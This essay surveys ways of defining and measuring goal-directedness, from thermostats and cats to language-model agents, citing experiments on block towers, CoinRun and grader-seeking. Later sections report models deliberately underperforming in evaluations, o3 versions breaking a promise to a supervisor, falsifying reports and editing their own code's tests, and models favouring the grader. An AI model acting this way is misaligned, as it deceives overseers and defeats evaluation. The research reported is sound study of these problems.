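Suppose the task is to build the tallest possible tower from two of five blocks, whose heights are random between 5 and 10 cm. A random pair averages 15 cm and the best pair 17.5 cm. One model measures the blocks well enough to average 17 cm but averages only 16.5 cm. It gains 1.5 cm over a random pair out of a possible 2 cm, so its score is 0.75. A second model measures badly and could average only 16 cm, which it does. Like a clumsy cat that does its best, it scores 1, even though its towers are shorter than the first model's.

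Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, in a simulated world of three, four or five blocks. Each measurement of a block had a random error with a standard deviation of 10 per cent of the block's height, and the models were told that they could measure again to improve their estimates. Besides the tower task, the models had to divide blocks of known height into two towers as equal as possible. In another version they also had to build the towers, and in a combined task they had to measure the blocks first. In the building task, each action had a 20 per cent chance of being replaced by a random one, and there was the same chance that an irrelevant Wikipedia passage would appear.

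Everitt and colleagues estimated what each model could achieve by testing it separately on the parts of each task, such as measuring one block or building a specified pair of towers. They ran every task and subtask 30 times for each number of blocks, then used 10,000 simulations per setting to combine the subtask errors into an achievable result for the whole task.

No model clearly made full use of its abilities on the tower task or the combined task. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, and their shortfall was small enough to be due to chance. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, noted that it should probably take several measurements, and continued without taking them. Three of its five readings were above 10 cm, the maximum block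 height.

The building task separated failure from lack of effort most clearly. No model did it perfectly, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash still scored very high because they built about as well as in the separate test. GPT-4 and GPT-4o scored lower because they were nearly perfect builders in the separate test but no better than the other models in the full task. Encouragement made only a modest difference. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, but they stayed well below what it could have achieved.

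This method makes the clause about obstacles partly testable. Woodfield had no independent way to identify what stood between a system and its goal, whereas Everitt and colleagues measure one kind of obstacle, lack of ability, in separate tests. To separate lack of ability from lack of effort, they have to assume that the model understands how the parts of a task fit together, because otherwise poor planning will look like lack of effort. They also have to assume that it tries at least as hard in the short tests as in the long task. The score covers only the goal in the prompt, so a model that stops measuring early may be pursuing another goal it acquired in training, such as finishing quickly.

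The results are also limited to one simulated world and to models that are now well out of date. Everitt and colleagues left out reasoning models, which often invented the environment's responses, and runs that did not finish in a reasonable number of steps. Such unfinished runs were rare for the larger models, but leaving them out removes some of the failures that a theory of goals has to explain.

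The method still cannot handle missing or impossible goals. Rajcic and Søgaard suggest that it might handle a stone that supposedly craves cheese but cannot move, because the best the stone can do is so limited. But the stone's actual, random and best achievable results are all the same, so its score is 0/0, which is undefined. The score is also undefined for the mouse in the grid without cheese.

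Measures of persistence can cover such cases. Everitt and colleagues mention a psychological test in which people try to form words from sets of letters, some of which form no word at all, and the experimenter records how long they keep trying. In their own related task, models had to build a tower of 15 blocks, which fell at a certain height, and could then rebuild it or give up. Apart from the Gemini models, those with higher goal-directedness scores tended to build higher towers. But some of the weaker models got stuck in a loop and measured the same block again and again, which looks like determination if one only counts the measurements.

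A model might also hold back in the separate tests on purpose. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) cites research in which models underperformed during evaluation, arguably to avoid modification or oversight. Suppose the model that scored 0.75 measured so carelessly in the separate test that its achievable average appeared to be 16.5 cm instead of 17 cm. Its score would rise to 1, even though it built the same towers.

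## A cat that would take a mouse or cream: too many candidate goals

When Everitt and colleagues scored language models, they knew the goal because they had written it in the prompt. But an observer has to infer a cat's goal from its behaviour, and Scheffler argued in 1963 that behaviour doesn't determine which goal the cat has. A cat crouching at a mousehole would chase a mouse if one came out, but it would also go for a bowl of cream if someone put one within reach. In Scheffler's example neither happens, and the crouching could have been the beginning of either.

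Scheffler called this the difficulty of multiple goals. It comes from trying to deal with failure, since a theory that counts what the cat would do in other circumstances has to count drinking the cream too. Tugby compares this to "mimicry" in the debate about dispositions. David Lewis imagined a styrofoam dish that is not fragile but makes a noise when struck, which annoys someone nearby so much that he tears the dish apart. The dish passes a simple test for fragility because it would break if someone struck it, just as the cat passes a simple test for having cream as its goal.

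In 1984 the philosopher Douglas Ehring described a case in which the observable results are plentiful but misleading. A bird of prey is trying to kill, but it always misses slightly and only wounds. It does this from every starting position and however the prey dodges, so wounding appears to be its goal. Cybernetic accounts partly avoid this problem because they require persistence, which involves compensating for changes in circumstances. A bird whose goal was to wound would strike more gently at a frail animal that its usual blow would kill. If it strikes just as hard and the animal dies, it was not persisting toward wounding. But if the bird also misjudges frail prey by just enough to leave them alive, the definition has to count wounding as its goal.

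### Nested target sets

The definition of an optimizing system has the same difficulty. If a system reaches a target set T, it also reaches every larger set that contains T. Flint requires only that the target set be smaller than the basin of attraction, so many of these larger sets also qualify as targets.

Suppose a system has 100 states, numbered 0 to 99. From any of them it goes to state 0 at the next step and stays there. To be strict about size, we'll allow target sets of at most ten states, a tenth of the basin. Every such set that contains state 0 qualifies, and its other members can be any nine or fewer of the remaining 99 states. The number of qualifying sets is therefore

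C(99, 0) + C(99, 1) + … + C(99, 9) = 1,918,314,818,520,

where C(99, k) is the number of ways to choose k states out of 99. A system that only ever goes to state 0 has about 1.9 trillion target sets.

Requiring that the system never leave the target set after entering it reduces this number if the system moves gradually. If it counts down from 99 to 0 one state at a time, a target set that contains state 5 must also contain 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0, and only ten sets of ten or fewer states qualify. But if the system jumps straight to 0, the requirement excludes nothing, because every set that contains state 0 meets it.

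Flint could reply that the definition requires only that a system have a target set, not that we can tell which one is its goal. This answers part of the objection, since a system with 1.9 trillion target sets is still an optimizing system. But whether a system is retargetable depends on which set the observer has in mind. Turning a thermostat's dial from 20 to 22 degrees changes its target if the observer describes the target as the temperature on the dial, but not if the observer describes it as any temperature between 15 and 25 degrees.

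The natural remedy is to choose the smallest set that the system reliably reaches. In the example this is state 0 alone, which is the intuitive answer. The optimization score from earlier, log₂(basin/target), is also higher for state 0 (6.6 bits) than for a set of ten states (3.3 bits).

Some goals are broad, however, and the smallest set that a system ends up in leaves out other outcomes that would have met the goal equally well. Flint's target set for a tree contains every configuration in which the tree has reached its full height, whatever the shape of its branches. If the tree grows beside a wall, it may always end up leaning away from the wall. The smallest set then contains only leaning trees, although Flint's target doesn't require leaning. Similarly, if a person wants any flat that costs less than £1,000 a month and always rents the first one on the list, the smallest set contains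 only that flat, and we would wrongly conclude that the person wanted it in particular.

### Goals that always occur together

Two candidate goals can also pick out the same states. In many older thermostats, a strip of two metals bends as it warms and switches off the heating when it has bent far enough. As long as the strip is as warm as the room, the room is at 20°C exactly when the strip has a certain bend. "Keep the room at 20°C" and "keep the strip bent this much" therefore describe the same target set, so we can't choose between them by the size of the set.

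In the extreme version of the problem, every system counts as optimizing for whatever it does. For example, someone could rank the states of drifting smoke in the order it passes through them, and the smoke would then count as optimizing. *Defining optimization* compares this to a familiar point about utility functions, which assign higher numbers to better outcomes. For any series of choices, there is some utility function that those choices maximize.

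Flint's definition is harder to satisfy trivially, because many starting states have to lead to the same target set. Naming that set in advance keeps an observer from choosing it to fit the result, but someone still has to decide which set to name.

### Scoring goals by how well they predict

We can compare candidate goals with the measure that Rajcic and Søgaard applied to the mouse without cheese. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) base it on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we are justified in ascribing a goal to a system when doing so helps us predict its behaviour. They call it maximum entropy goal-directedness, where "entropy" means the randomness of a system's choices. The measure is always relative to a utility function and to the variables the observer has chosen to describe the situation.

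In their example, a mouse starts in the middle of a grid with cheese on the left or the right, each with a probability of one half. The mouse can tell where the cheese is and goes towards it 80 per cent of the time. The calculation has four steps:

1. Choose a decision (which way the mouse goes), an outcome (whether it gets the cheese) and a utility function, here +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for not getting it.
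2. For each average utility the mouse could achieve, find the most random way of choosing that achieves it. This assumes nothing about the mouse except how well it does. For a single decision, the resulting model chooses an option with a probability proportional to e^(βu), where u is the expected utility of that option. With β = 0 the model flips a coin, and as β grows it chooses the better option more and more reliably.
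3. Find the β whose model best predicts what the mouse does. Here it is ln 2, because e^β/(e^β + e^(−β)) is then 0.8.
4. Compare this model's predictions with those of a coin flip. The average logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the mouse's actual moves is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2, or −0.50. For a coin flip it is ln 0.5, or −0.69. The score is the difference, 0.19.

A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options. Doubling the utilities doesn't change the score, because the best β is then half as large. If the goal is unknown, the observer tries every utility function in some class and keeps the highest score.

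This partly answers Scheffler. Suppose a cat can spend the evening in any of four places, including by the mousehole and in the kitchen, where there is cream. It is at the mousehole on 80 per cent of evenings and divides the rest equally among the other three places. If only the mousehole has utility, the score is 0.67. If only the kitchen does, the score is 0.12, and the best β is negative, which means that this score is for avoiding the kitchen. (MacDermott and colleagues point out that their measure scores consistently avoiding an outcome as highly as pursuing it, and that a minus sign would distinguish the two.) The goal has to explain where the cat goes now, so it no longer matters that the cat would drink cream if someone brought it. However, "catch a mouse" and "catch any small animal that comes out of the hole" both score 0.67.

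The measure also gives higher scores for smaller targets. A mouse that always goes to square 0 out of 100 scores ln 100, or 4.6, if only that square has any utility. If ten squares including that one are equally good, the best model spreads its predictions over all ten, and the score drops to 2.3. In bits, these scores are 6.6 and 3.3, the same as before.

An experiment by MacDermott and colleagues shows how this affects broad goals. An agent had to cross a grid of 4 by 10 squares from the top left to the top right. It had to avoid a cliff along the top row, and wind sometimes blew it towards the edge. The goal region was one, two, three or four squares long. For each length, they calculated an optimal policy's score for the true goal. They also trained a small neural network to find the utility function with the highest score.

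| Length of goal region | Score for the true goal | Highest score the search found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 square | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 squares | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 squares | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 squares | 18.9 | 35.4 |

The policy always headed for the nearest squares of the goal region, so a narrower goal than the true one predicted its path better. An observer who had only the scores would have got the goal wrong in three cases out of four. (In the first row, the search did worse than the true goal because it isn't certain to find the best utility function.)

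The measure also fails to separate ends from means. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system's decisions affect a final outcome only through an intermediate one, the system scores at least as high for the intermediate outcome as for the final one. Suppose a cat's pouncing affects its stomach only through whether it catches a mouse, and a caught mouse fills the stomach nine times out of ten. If a full stomach is worth 1 and an empty one 0, we can assign a caught mouse the value 0.9 and a missed one 0. Each way of pouncing then has the same average utility whether the goal is to fill the stomach or to catch a mouse, so the first goal predicts the cat's behavior no better than the second.

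They see this as an advantage, because an observer can look for long-term goals without waiting for the long term. But for someone who wants to know which goal is the real one, this proves that the end cannot score higher than the means. The result doesn't cover means that vary with the circumstances. For example, the mouse in the grid sometimes needs to be on the left and sometimes on the right, so it scores zero for being on the left.

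The trivial claim can return if the chosen variables include the system's own actions. With a complicated enough utility function, any system that behaves in a fixed way gets the maximum score for goal-directedness towards those actions. MacDermott and colleagues therefore say that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes would not be very informative. They avoid the problem by leaving a system's actions out of the outcomes, and mention penalties for complex utility functions as an alternative. But if the observer also leaves out the variable that the system is pursuing, the system's score may be misleadingly low.

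### Goals at any grain

Rajcic and Søgaard turn the choice of description into a general objection. A mouse might want this piece of cheese or any cheese, and it might want to eat the cheese now or secure it for later. A tennis player might want to win, or to win by a certain margin. Adding a proposition to a list that describes a goal produces a description of a more specific goal, and Rajcic and Søgaard see no general way to tell which of the two goals a system has. This is another form of the nested-target argument, since each added proposition shrinks the set of states that fit the description.

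They conclude that no measure of goal-directedness is objective. On Dennett's view, several ascriptions of goals can be equally valid if each predicts well in its own context, so a score measures how well a model fits a system rather than a property of the system itself. They also doubt that such models extend beyond toy cases. Suppose two mice compete for the cheese and one walks away. To tell whether it is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell, the other must reason about the first mouse's reasoning, and the calculations quickly become unmanageable.

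MacDermott and colleagues had already conceded part of this point by describing their score as the evidence that a set of variables provides about goal-directedness. Rajcic and Søgaard discuss another reply, that measures of goals remain useful in practice even if goals are elusive in theory. They largely accept this reply, and ask only that people state their modelling assumptions and use the measures in suitable settings.

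Their conclusion is stronger than their argument supports. A car's speed depends on whether we measure it relative to the road or to another car, but once we specify which, the speed is objective. A score that depends on a choice of variables can be objective in the same way. They do establish that "What is its goal?" may have no single answer until someone specifies how fine a distinction is wanted. Some of their questions can also be answered by experiment. To find out whether the mouse wants this particular piece of cheese, someone can replace it with another piece and watch what the mouse does.

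### Pulling coinciding goals apart

Replacing the cheese is an example of a general fix for cases where two goals coincide in every situation observed so far. An experimenter creates a situation in which the goals differ and sees which one the system follows. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that such interventions might distinguish true goals from ones that happen to fit the observed behavior, but they leave this to future work.

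We can test the thermostat by holding a candle under its metal strip. The strip bends, the heating goes off and the room gets cold, so the system follows the temperature of the strip and not that of the room. But this test gives the same result for any regulator, because anyone who controls a measurement can mislead a device that depends on it. By this standard, no thermostat has the goal of warming a room, and a missile that chases a decoy never had the goal of hitting the ship. We could equally say that both have the goals we thought they had and have made a mistake.

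*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes a well-known experiment of this kind. The researchers trained neural networks to play CoinRun, a simple video game in which an agent runs and jumps past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. They used reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a reward, and the agent was rewarded only for reaching the coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so "get the coin" and "go to the right" led to the same behaviour. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles competently but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

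Counting coins alone would have hidden this result. In a later version of the experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got the coin in 59.13 per cent of the test levels, and a baseline agent got it in 55.50 per cent. The first figure alone would suggest a fairly strong interest in coins, but the small difference between the two may only mean that the trained agent was better at staying alive.

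The agent might have been heading for the wall instead of just going to the right, because the coin had always been next to a wall. Langosco and colleagues therefore made the end wall permeable. The agent reached it 114 times and went through it every time, which supports "go to the right". Yet the part of the network that estimates future reward gave the highest values to positions just before the wall, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference. That part seemed to have learned a different goal from the part that chose the moves.

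Langosco and colleagues also separated other pairs of candidate goals. They trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89 per cent of the time, so it was following colour more than shape. Another agent got rewards for opening chests, each of which used up a key. It trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. When tested in mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half of the keys were useless. This intervention separated a means from an end, which the predictive score could not have done from the training mazes alone.

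Training can also remove an ambiguity. Langosco and colleagues found that the agent pursued the coin much better when the coin was placed at random in just 2 per cent of the training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins placed anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to find coins anywhere in the level.

These tests can only separate candidates that someone has thought of, and Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that other objectives might explain what their agents did. In the example with 100 states, narrowing 1.9 trillion target sets to one would take 41 tests, even if each test eliminated half of those remaining. Test results can also be ambiguous. If we remove the mouse and the cat turns to the cream, its goal may have been "mouse or cream" all along, or it may have a second goal for when the mouse is out of reach. Putting out both at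 once would show which it prefers, but a preference for the mouse is compatible with either interpretation. And the agent that ran past the coin may not have recognized it in an unfamiliar place, in which case it made a mistake, as the missile with the decoy perhaps did.

### What a model believes about its grader

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) addresses the problem of mistakes by changing what a system believes instead of what is in front of it. In reinforcement learning for language models, an automated grader often scores the model's answers. A model that tries to do what its developers intend and one that tries to score well with the grader behave identically whenever the grader rewards what the developers intend. The paper calls a model reward-seeking to the extent that its beliefs about what the grader rewards guide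 its behaviour.

Putting the grader's preferences in the prompt is unreliable, because models sometimes recognize this as a test and do what they think the tester wants. Højmark and colleagues instead trained models on thousands of invented news articles, memos and academic papers that presented the preferences as fact. The documents described what the grader rewards but not how AI models respond, so the models could not imitate a described response.

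Changing one belief at a time did not work. Højmark and colleagues had trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership, and then gave it documents about a fictional EU law in favour of a certain style of code. It reasoned that the leadership would want to comply with the law, and adopted the style. Similarly, a model that learns what the grader likes may infer that users like it too and adopt it for their sake. The documents therefore had to set two parties against each other. One copy of a model learned that the grader wants A and the leadership wants B, and another copy learned the reverse. The measure is

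gap = (rate of A when the grader wants A and the leadership B) − (rate of A when the grader wants B and the leadership A).

A positive gap means the model favours the grader. To check the method, they applied it to three models they had trained to please users, the grader and the leadership respectively. On short programming tasks, it identified the right party for all three. On three other sets of tasks, the model trained to please users slightly favoured the grader. They attribute this to incomplete training and to the original model's leaning towards the grader.

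They then tested versions of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 from different stages of a training run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. In one task, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, and must then choose between keeping the promise and completing a programming job. A late version broke the promise 87 per cent of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task and the leadership wants honesty, and 9 per cent of the time if it had learned the reverse. For an early version, the figures were 40 and 24 per cent, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training. The late version had already broken the promise close to 87 per cent of the time before it saw any documents, so the main change was that it kept the promise far more often after learning that the grader rewards honesty.

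As with promises, the early and late versions differed on a task that tempted the model to falsify reports. Højmark and colleagues also tested harmless matters of style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks, on 14 sets of programming tasks. On average, the preference for the grader over each of the other parties grew during training, while the preferences among those other parties changed comparatively little. A model that had learned to cheat by editing the tests of its own code sided with the grader much more than the original model did. On one feature of style, the average gap was 86 points instead of 33.

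This is better evidence about goals than the coin experiment, because it is harder to explain as a failure to notice something. The late model sometimes mentioned in its reasoning what both parties wanted, then chose what the grader wanted. But the experiment covers one training run and mostly short programming tasks, and the extra training may have changed more than the model's beliefs. The experiment also compares only the parties in the documents. Højmark and colleagues acknowledge that something they did not test, such as OpenAI's published specification of how its models should behave, might influence the model more than the grader does.

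The question of how finely to specify the goal also comes up again, because they use "grader" for whatever scores a model in training, evaluates it before release or monitors it in use. A model that cares about all of these could give the same results here as one that cares only about its score in training. They also count a model as reward-seeking whether it wants the grader's approval for its own sake or only to keep anyone from modifying it. Another set of documents could help separate these two motives by describing a grader whose scores no longer affect the model's training. A model that wants approval for its own sake would still try to please this grader, while one that only wants to avoid modification would have no reason to. We would still not know why the second model wants to avoid modification.

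## A liver and its owner: who decides where the system ends

Someone has to decide where a system ends before an observer can ask what goal it has. Rosenblueth and colleagues left this decision to the observer. Their method starts from an object "relatively abstracted from its surroundings", but they give no rule for separating the two. An observer can treat the torpedo, the torpedo and the submarine that fired it, or only the torpedo's rudder as the object.

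The observer also decides whether to interpret the object's behaviour as directed to a goal. Taylor suggested that it is hard to pick out the goal of anything inanimate without tacitly bringing in human purposes. The narrower term "teleological" does not avoid this difficulty, because Rosenblueth and colleagues define it by an error, the difference between the object's present state and "the final state interpreted as the purpose".

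"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" argues that some machines are intrinsically purposeful, because a torpedo's own mechanism steers it to a target, whereas anyone can fire a gun at random. It also holds that the purpose of a person's voluntary act is a physiological fact, not a matter of interpretation. Someone who decides to drink chooses the goal of bringing the glass to the mouth, and the muscles follow without separate commands. The paper uses this to explain why physiologists had failed to reproduce voluntary action by stimulating the motor regions of the brain, since the stimulation sets off the output pathways but not a purpose.

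Neither answer removes the need for an observer. The one about voluntary acts does not help with torpedoes, and the one about intrinsic purpose works only if the observer has already drawn a suitable border around the system. The torpedo's casing contains a sensor, a circuit and a rudder, but if the observer draws the border around the rudder alone, the system just turns whenever a current reaches it and has no more of a goal than the gun has. Nahas revives a related complaint by mid-twentieth-century continental philosophers, who said the cyberneticians failed to recognize that a goal has to originate in an agent to whom we can ascribe it.

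### A gas that wants to shrink

The physicist Inés Samengo goes further than these critics. In *The role of the observer in goal-directed behavior* (2017), she argues that the same physical process may or may not show goal-directed behaviour, depending on what the observer marks off as the agent. She equates goal-directed behaviour with a fall in entropy, in which many initial states lead to few final ones. But the basic laws of physics are reversible, so information about a system's initial state can move elsewhere but never disappears. A system therefore has a goal, in her sense, only if the observer draws its border so that this information ends up outside.

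Her main example is Maxwell's demon, a thought experiment from nineteenth-century physics. A gas fills two chambers joined by a small hole with a sliding door. A demon opens the door for molecules coming from the right and closes it to those coming from the left, so all the gas eventually ends up in the left chamber, wherever the molecules started. Someone who watched only the gas could accurately say that it wants to shrink.

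Suppose there are 100 molecules and we describe each one only by which chamber it is in. The gas then has 2¹⁰⁰ possible starting arrangements and one final arrangement. But the demon's memory starts blank and ends with one of 2¹⁰⁰ possible records of where every molecule came from. We can calculate the earlier score, the logarithm of the ratio of starting states to final states, for three different borders.

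| What the observer counts as the system | Possible states at the start | Possible states at the end | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The gas | 2¹⁰⁰ | 1 | 100 bits |
| The demon and its memory | 1 | 2¹⁰⁰ | −100 bits |
| The gas and the demon | 2¹⁰⁰ | 2¹⁰⁰ | 0 bits |

The demon could erase its memory, but that takes energy, and the information would then pass into the heat of the surroundings. Samengo finds the same pattern in living things. She writes that plants grow because we define a plant as the stuff that grows every spring and leave out what it drops every autumn.

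She concludes that purposeful agents are mental constructs that observers make because they help with prediction. If the demon works only on some days, the claim that the gas wants to shrink predicts badly on the others, and the observer needs a more complicated model. *Agency in Physics* (2020) reaches a similar view from the way physicists talk. When physicists write that an agent compresses a gas, the agent may be a person pushing a piston or a wind driving air down a mountainside. In both cases, the agent is the system whose physical connections the account leaves out.

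The observer chooses the border in these examples but not the numbers in the table, so nobody can give the demon a positive score just by interpreting it differently. The argument therefore shows that goal-directedness is a relation between a process and a border. This is a weaker claim than Samengo's conclusion that agents do not exist in themselves.

Another problem with Samengo's criterion is that a fall in entropy shows where order appears but not what produces it. The border with the highest score encloses the gas, which only gets sorted, and leaves out the demon that operates the door. She accepts this, and writes that ascribing agency means ignoring "who really did the job", but for many purposes we want to know who did.

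### The liver and the bank balance

In his 2018 discussion of the bottle cap, Filan gave a second counterexample to definitions that compare what happens with a system to what would happen without it. This one concerns the liver, and it raises the question of who decides where the system ends. Without a liver, a person would die and earn nothing. Given how the rest of the body works, it is also hard to think of anything the liver could do to raise the person's income much further. By these definitions, the liver therefore optimizes its owner's bank balance.

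Suppose the owner earns £3,000 a month, would earn nothing if the liver behaved at random, and would still earn £3,000 if the liver worked perfectly. The liver would then score (3,000 − 0)/(3,000 − 0) = 1, or full goal-directedness, on the measure that Everitt and colleagues designed for language models.

Filan thought it was more accurate to say that the liver breaks down toxic substances, makes proteins and produces chemicals needed for digestion. He had conceded that the bottle cap doesn't meet Yudkowsky's definition, because it can be described more simply as a rigid object. The liver is too complicated for such a simple description. One reader suggested that the liver is only the product of an optimizer. Filan answered that if we identify such products by comparing the world with and without them, the Earth's crust is the product of something that optimizes the number of Holiday Inns,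 since there would be far fewer of them without the crust.

In *The ground of optimization*, Flint takes the system to be the person, liver included, and the whole human economy. Its basin of attraction contains the configurations in which a healthy person has the goal of making money, and its target set contains those in which the person's bank balance is high. This is an optimizing system, and the liver is necessary to it. Flint thinks asking whether the liver does the optimizing is like asking whether a planet or its star does the orbiting, so he rejects the question. He proposes that we give up the concept of an optimizer and ask only whether a whole system is optimizing.

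This avoids the absurd result about the liver, and it also suits the tree, which nobody can divide into a part that optimizes and a part being optimized. But it gives up some reasonable claims. In a comment on the essay, Filan explained that he does consider the liver an optimizer, since it keeps conditions in the body stable, and denies only that it optimizes income. Flint could express the first claim by treating the liver and the blood as the system. However, food and hormones enter that system from outside, so it isn't closed, and the observer is again choosing a convenient border.

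The whole-system view also describes conflict poorly. Suppose two chess players are in a sealed room, and White is so much stronger that she wins from nearly any position, even if someone moves a few pieces during the game. The room is then an optimizing system whose target set contains the positions in which White has won. This description is correct, but it includes Black's attempts to win only as something that makes the game longer. The same difficulty arises when someone asks whether an AI system is working against its supervisors, because the question is about one part of the system that contains them both.

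### A black hole in a galaxy

One reader of Flint's essay passed on a question from the AI researcher Ramana Kumar. If someone adds a big black hole to the middle of a galaxy, does the galaxy become a system that optimizes for having a really big black hole there?

Whether a galaxy is an optimizing system by Flint's definition depends on how much of it we include. Gas in a disc close to the black hole loses energy through friction and spirals inwards, and keeps doing so after a small push, so that region qualifies. Most of the stars are much further out and will stay in orbit for far longer than the present age of the universe. If we include them and set a time limit of ten billion years, the system hardly moves towards the supposed target. We can't use Flint's requirement of a closed system to choose between these regions, because matter and light cross the edges of both, so neither is closed.

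Another reader proposed a way to describe, in Flint's terms, what a part such as the black hole contributes to a system. Under this definition, an object solves a task if adding it to an environment turns the whole into an optimizing system for the task's target set. A robot added to a room with a vase can solve the task of moving the vase. But the black hole also solves the task of enlarging itself, and a transplanted liver solves the task of making its new owner rich. The definition compares a system with and without one part, as the definitions that Filan criticized did, so it has the same counterexample.

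### Breaking one part at a time

Flint's notion of duality suggests a different way to find the optimizer. If someone moves the vase, the robot fetches it, but if someone scrambles the robot's memory, nothing corrects the damage. Perhaps the optimizer is the part whose disturbance breaks the process, and the thing being optimized is the part whose disturbance the process can correct.

A reader who liked this idea soon thought of a counterexample. A well-designed AI should keep working if one of its servers fails or some data on a disk becomes corrupted. Suppose three computers each calculate the robot's next movement, and the robot makes the movement that at least two of them agree on. If we disturb one computer at a time, the other two outvote it and the robot still delivers the vase. The test implies that none of the computers does any optimizing. We could disturb all three together, but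 only if we had already decided that they formed a single part, which is what the test was supposed to determine.

The test also includes things it should exclude. The liver passes because its owner's income stops when it fails. A fragile vase that a robot is delivering passes too, because smashing either one prevents the delivery.

To find the part that controls a system, it is better to ask which changes alter its target than which changes break the process. Another reader observed that tampering with a system's sensors retargets it more easily than tampering with the parts that carry out its actions. If we make a thermostat's sensor read 2 degrees too low, the room becomes 2 degrees warmer. If we cover part of the radiator, a good thermostat keeps the heat on for longer and the room returns to its old temperature. This difference suggests that the controlling part lies somewhere between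 the sensor and the radiator. The test also correctly rules out the liver as the part that directs its owner's pursuit of income, since no small change to the liver makes its owner work just as hard for fame instead of money.

The drawback is that changing almost any part of a system affects the outcome. Covering the whole radiator makes the room colder, and an observer must decide whether the system now has a colder target or is failing to reach the old one. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) makes this objection to using retargetability to find the agent in an optimizing system, and proposes a more specific experiment.

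### Changing what actions do

Kenton and colleagues define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects on the world. A policy is a rule for choosing actions based on the available information. The definition excludes a rock that happens to fit a water pipe exactly, because although the rock blocks the flow as well as any plug, it would not adapt if the pipe were wider.

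In their simplest example, a mouse stands on the middle square of three. The cheese is on the right square with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The floor is icy, so the mouse moves in its chosen direction with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the opposite way. If it chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. If it chooses left, its chance is 0.3.

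An experimenter changes the ice so that the mouse slips three times out of four, and gives it enough trials to notice. The better choice is now left, because choosing left usually takes the mouse to the right. A mouse that switches to left has adapted to a change in what its actions do. It would also switch if the experimenter didn't change the ice but usually put the cheese on the left.

A further experiment separates ends from means. If the experimenter gives out cheese at random, regardless of where the mouse is, the mouse no longer has any reason to respond to changes in the ice. It therefore cared about its position only as a way to get cheese. The predictive score that MacDermott and colleagues proposed could not tell an end from a means when the end depended on that means alone, because the means always scored at least as high as the end.

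Kenton and colleagues turn these experiments into an algorithm. For each variable in a model, such as the mouse's position, they add another for the mechanism that determines it, such as the slipperiness of the ice. The algorithm changes one mechanism at a time while holding the others fixed, and records which mechanisms respond. The researchers prove that it correctly identifies decisions and goals under certain assumptions, including that every agent always chooses optimally. The algorithm would therefore not identify a real mouse as an agent if the mouse failed to notice the change in the ice.

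The thermostat on its own also fails Kenton and colleagues' test for an agent, because it would not change its behavior if its actions had a different effect. Suppose someone replaces the heater with a cooler and connects it to the same switch. If the room is at 19 degrees and the dial is set to 20, the thermostat switches the cooler on and leaves it on as the room gets colder. But if the thermostat's designers had known about the cooler, they would have wired the switch the other way round, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. For the same reason, Kenton and colleagues count the training process in reinforcement learning as an agent, but generally not the resulting policy, which is frozen after training.

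To apply the test to the liver, suppose an employer begins to pay a worker more when there is more ammonia in their blood. A healthy liver removes ammonia, so it now lowers the worker's income, but it continues to remove ammonia as before. The worker, however, might respond to the offer by changing their diet or looking for another job. So the worker is an agent with respect to income and the liver is not, which is the answer Filan wanted. Unlike Flint, Kenton and colleagues can reach this answer without abandoning the question.

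However, they do not support Filan's other claim. If the liver's chemical reactions began to add ammonia to the blood instead of removing it, the liver would not stop them. In this respect it is like the thermostat. It would qualify as an agent only when considered together with natural selection, which would have favoured a different liver over many generations. Even then, the goal would be survival and reproduction, and income would matter only to the extent that it affected how many children people had.

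The result also depends on which variables the modeller includes. Suppose the employer offers a £5,000 bonus for a healthy result on a liver test, and the worker drinks less alcohol to get it. If the model includes drinking, the test result and income, it shows that drinking responds to the bonus while alcohol's effect on the liver stays the same, so the algorithm correctly identifies drinking as the decision. If the model omits drinking, the test result improves when it affects pay and would not otherwise. The algorithm then classifies the test result as a decision and income as its goal, which makes the liver an optimizer of its owner's income.

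Kenton and colleagues acknowledge this kind of dependence. If a model omits a decision, the variables that the decision directly affects are labelled as decisions instead. If it omits a goal, the variables that directly affect the goal are labelled as goals. Kenton and colleagues have no procedure for choosing the variables, but they advise modellers to pick ones that they know how to measure and change, and to avoid pairs in which a value of one rules out a value of the other. The second piece of advice resembles Nagel's demand for independent variables.

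Even the number of agents in a system can depend on how detailed the model of it is. In one common design for reinforcement learning, a critic estimates how much reward each action will bring, and an actor chooses the action with the highest estimate. A detailed model of this design contains two agents, an actor that seeks high estimates and a critic that seeks accurate ones. A coarser model contains a single agent that seeks reward. Kenton and colleagues regard both models as accurate.

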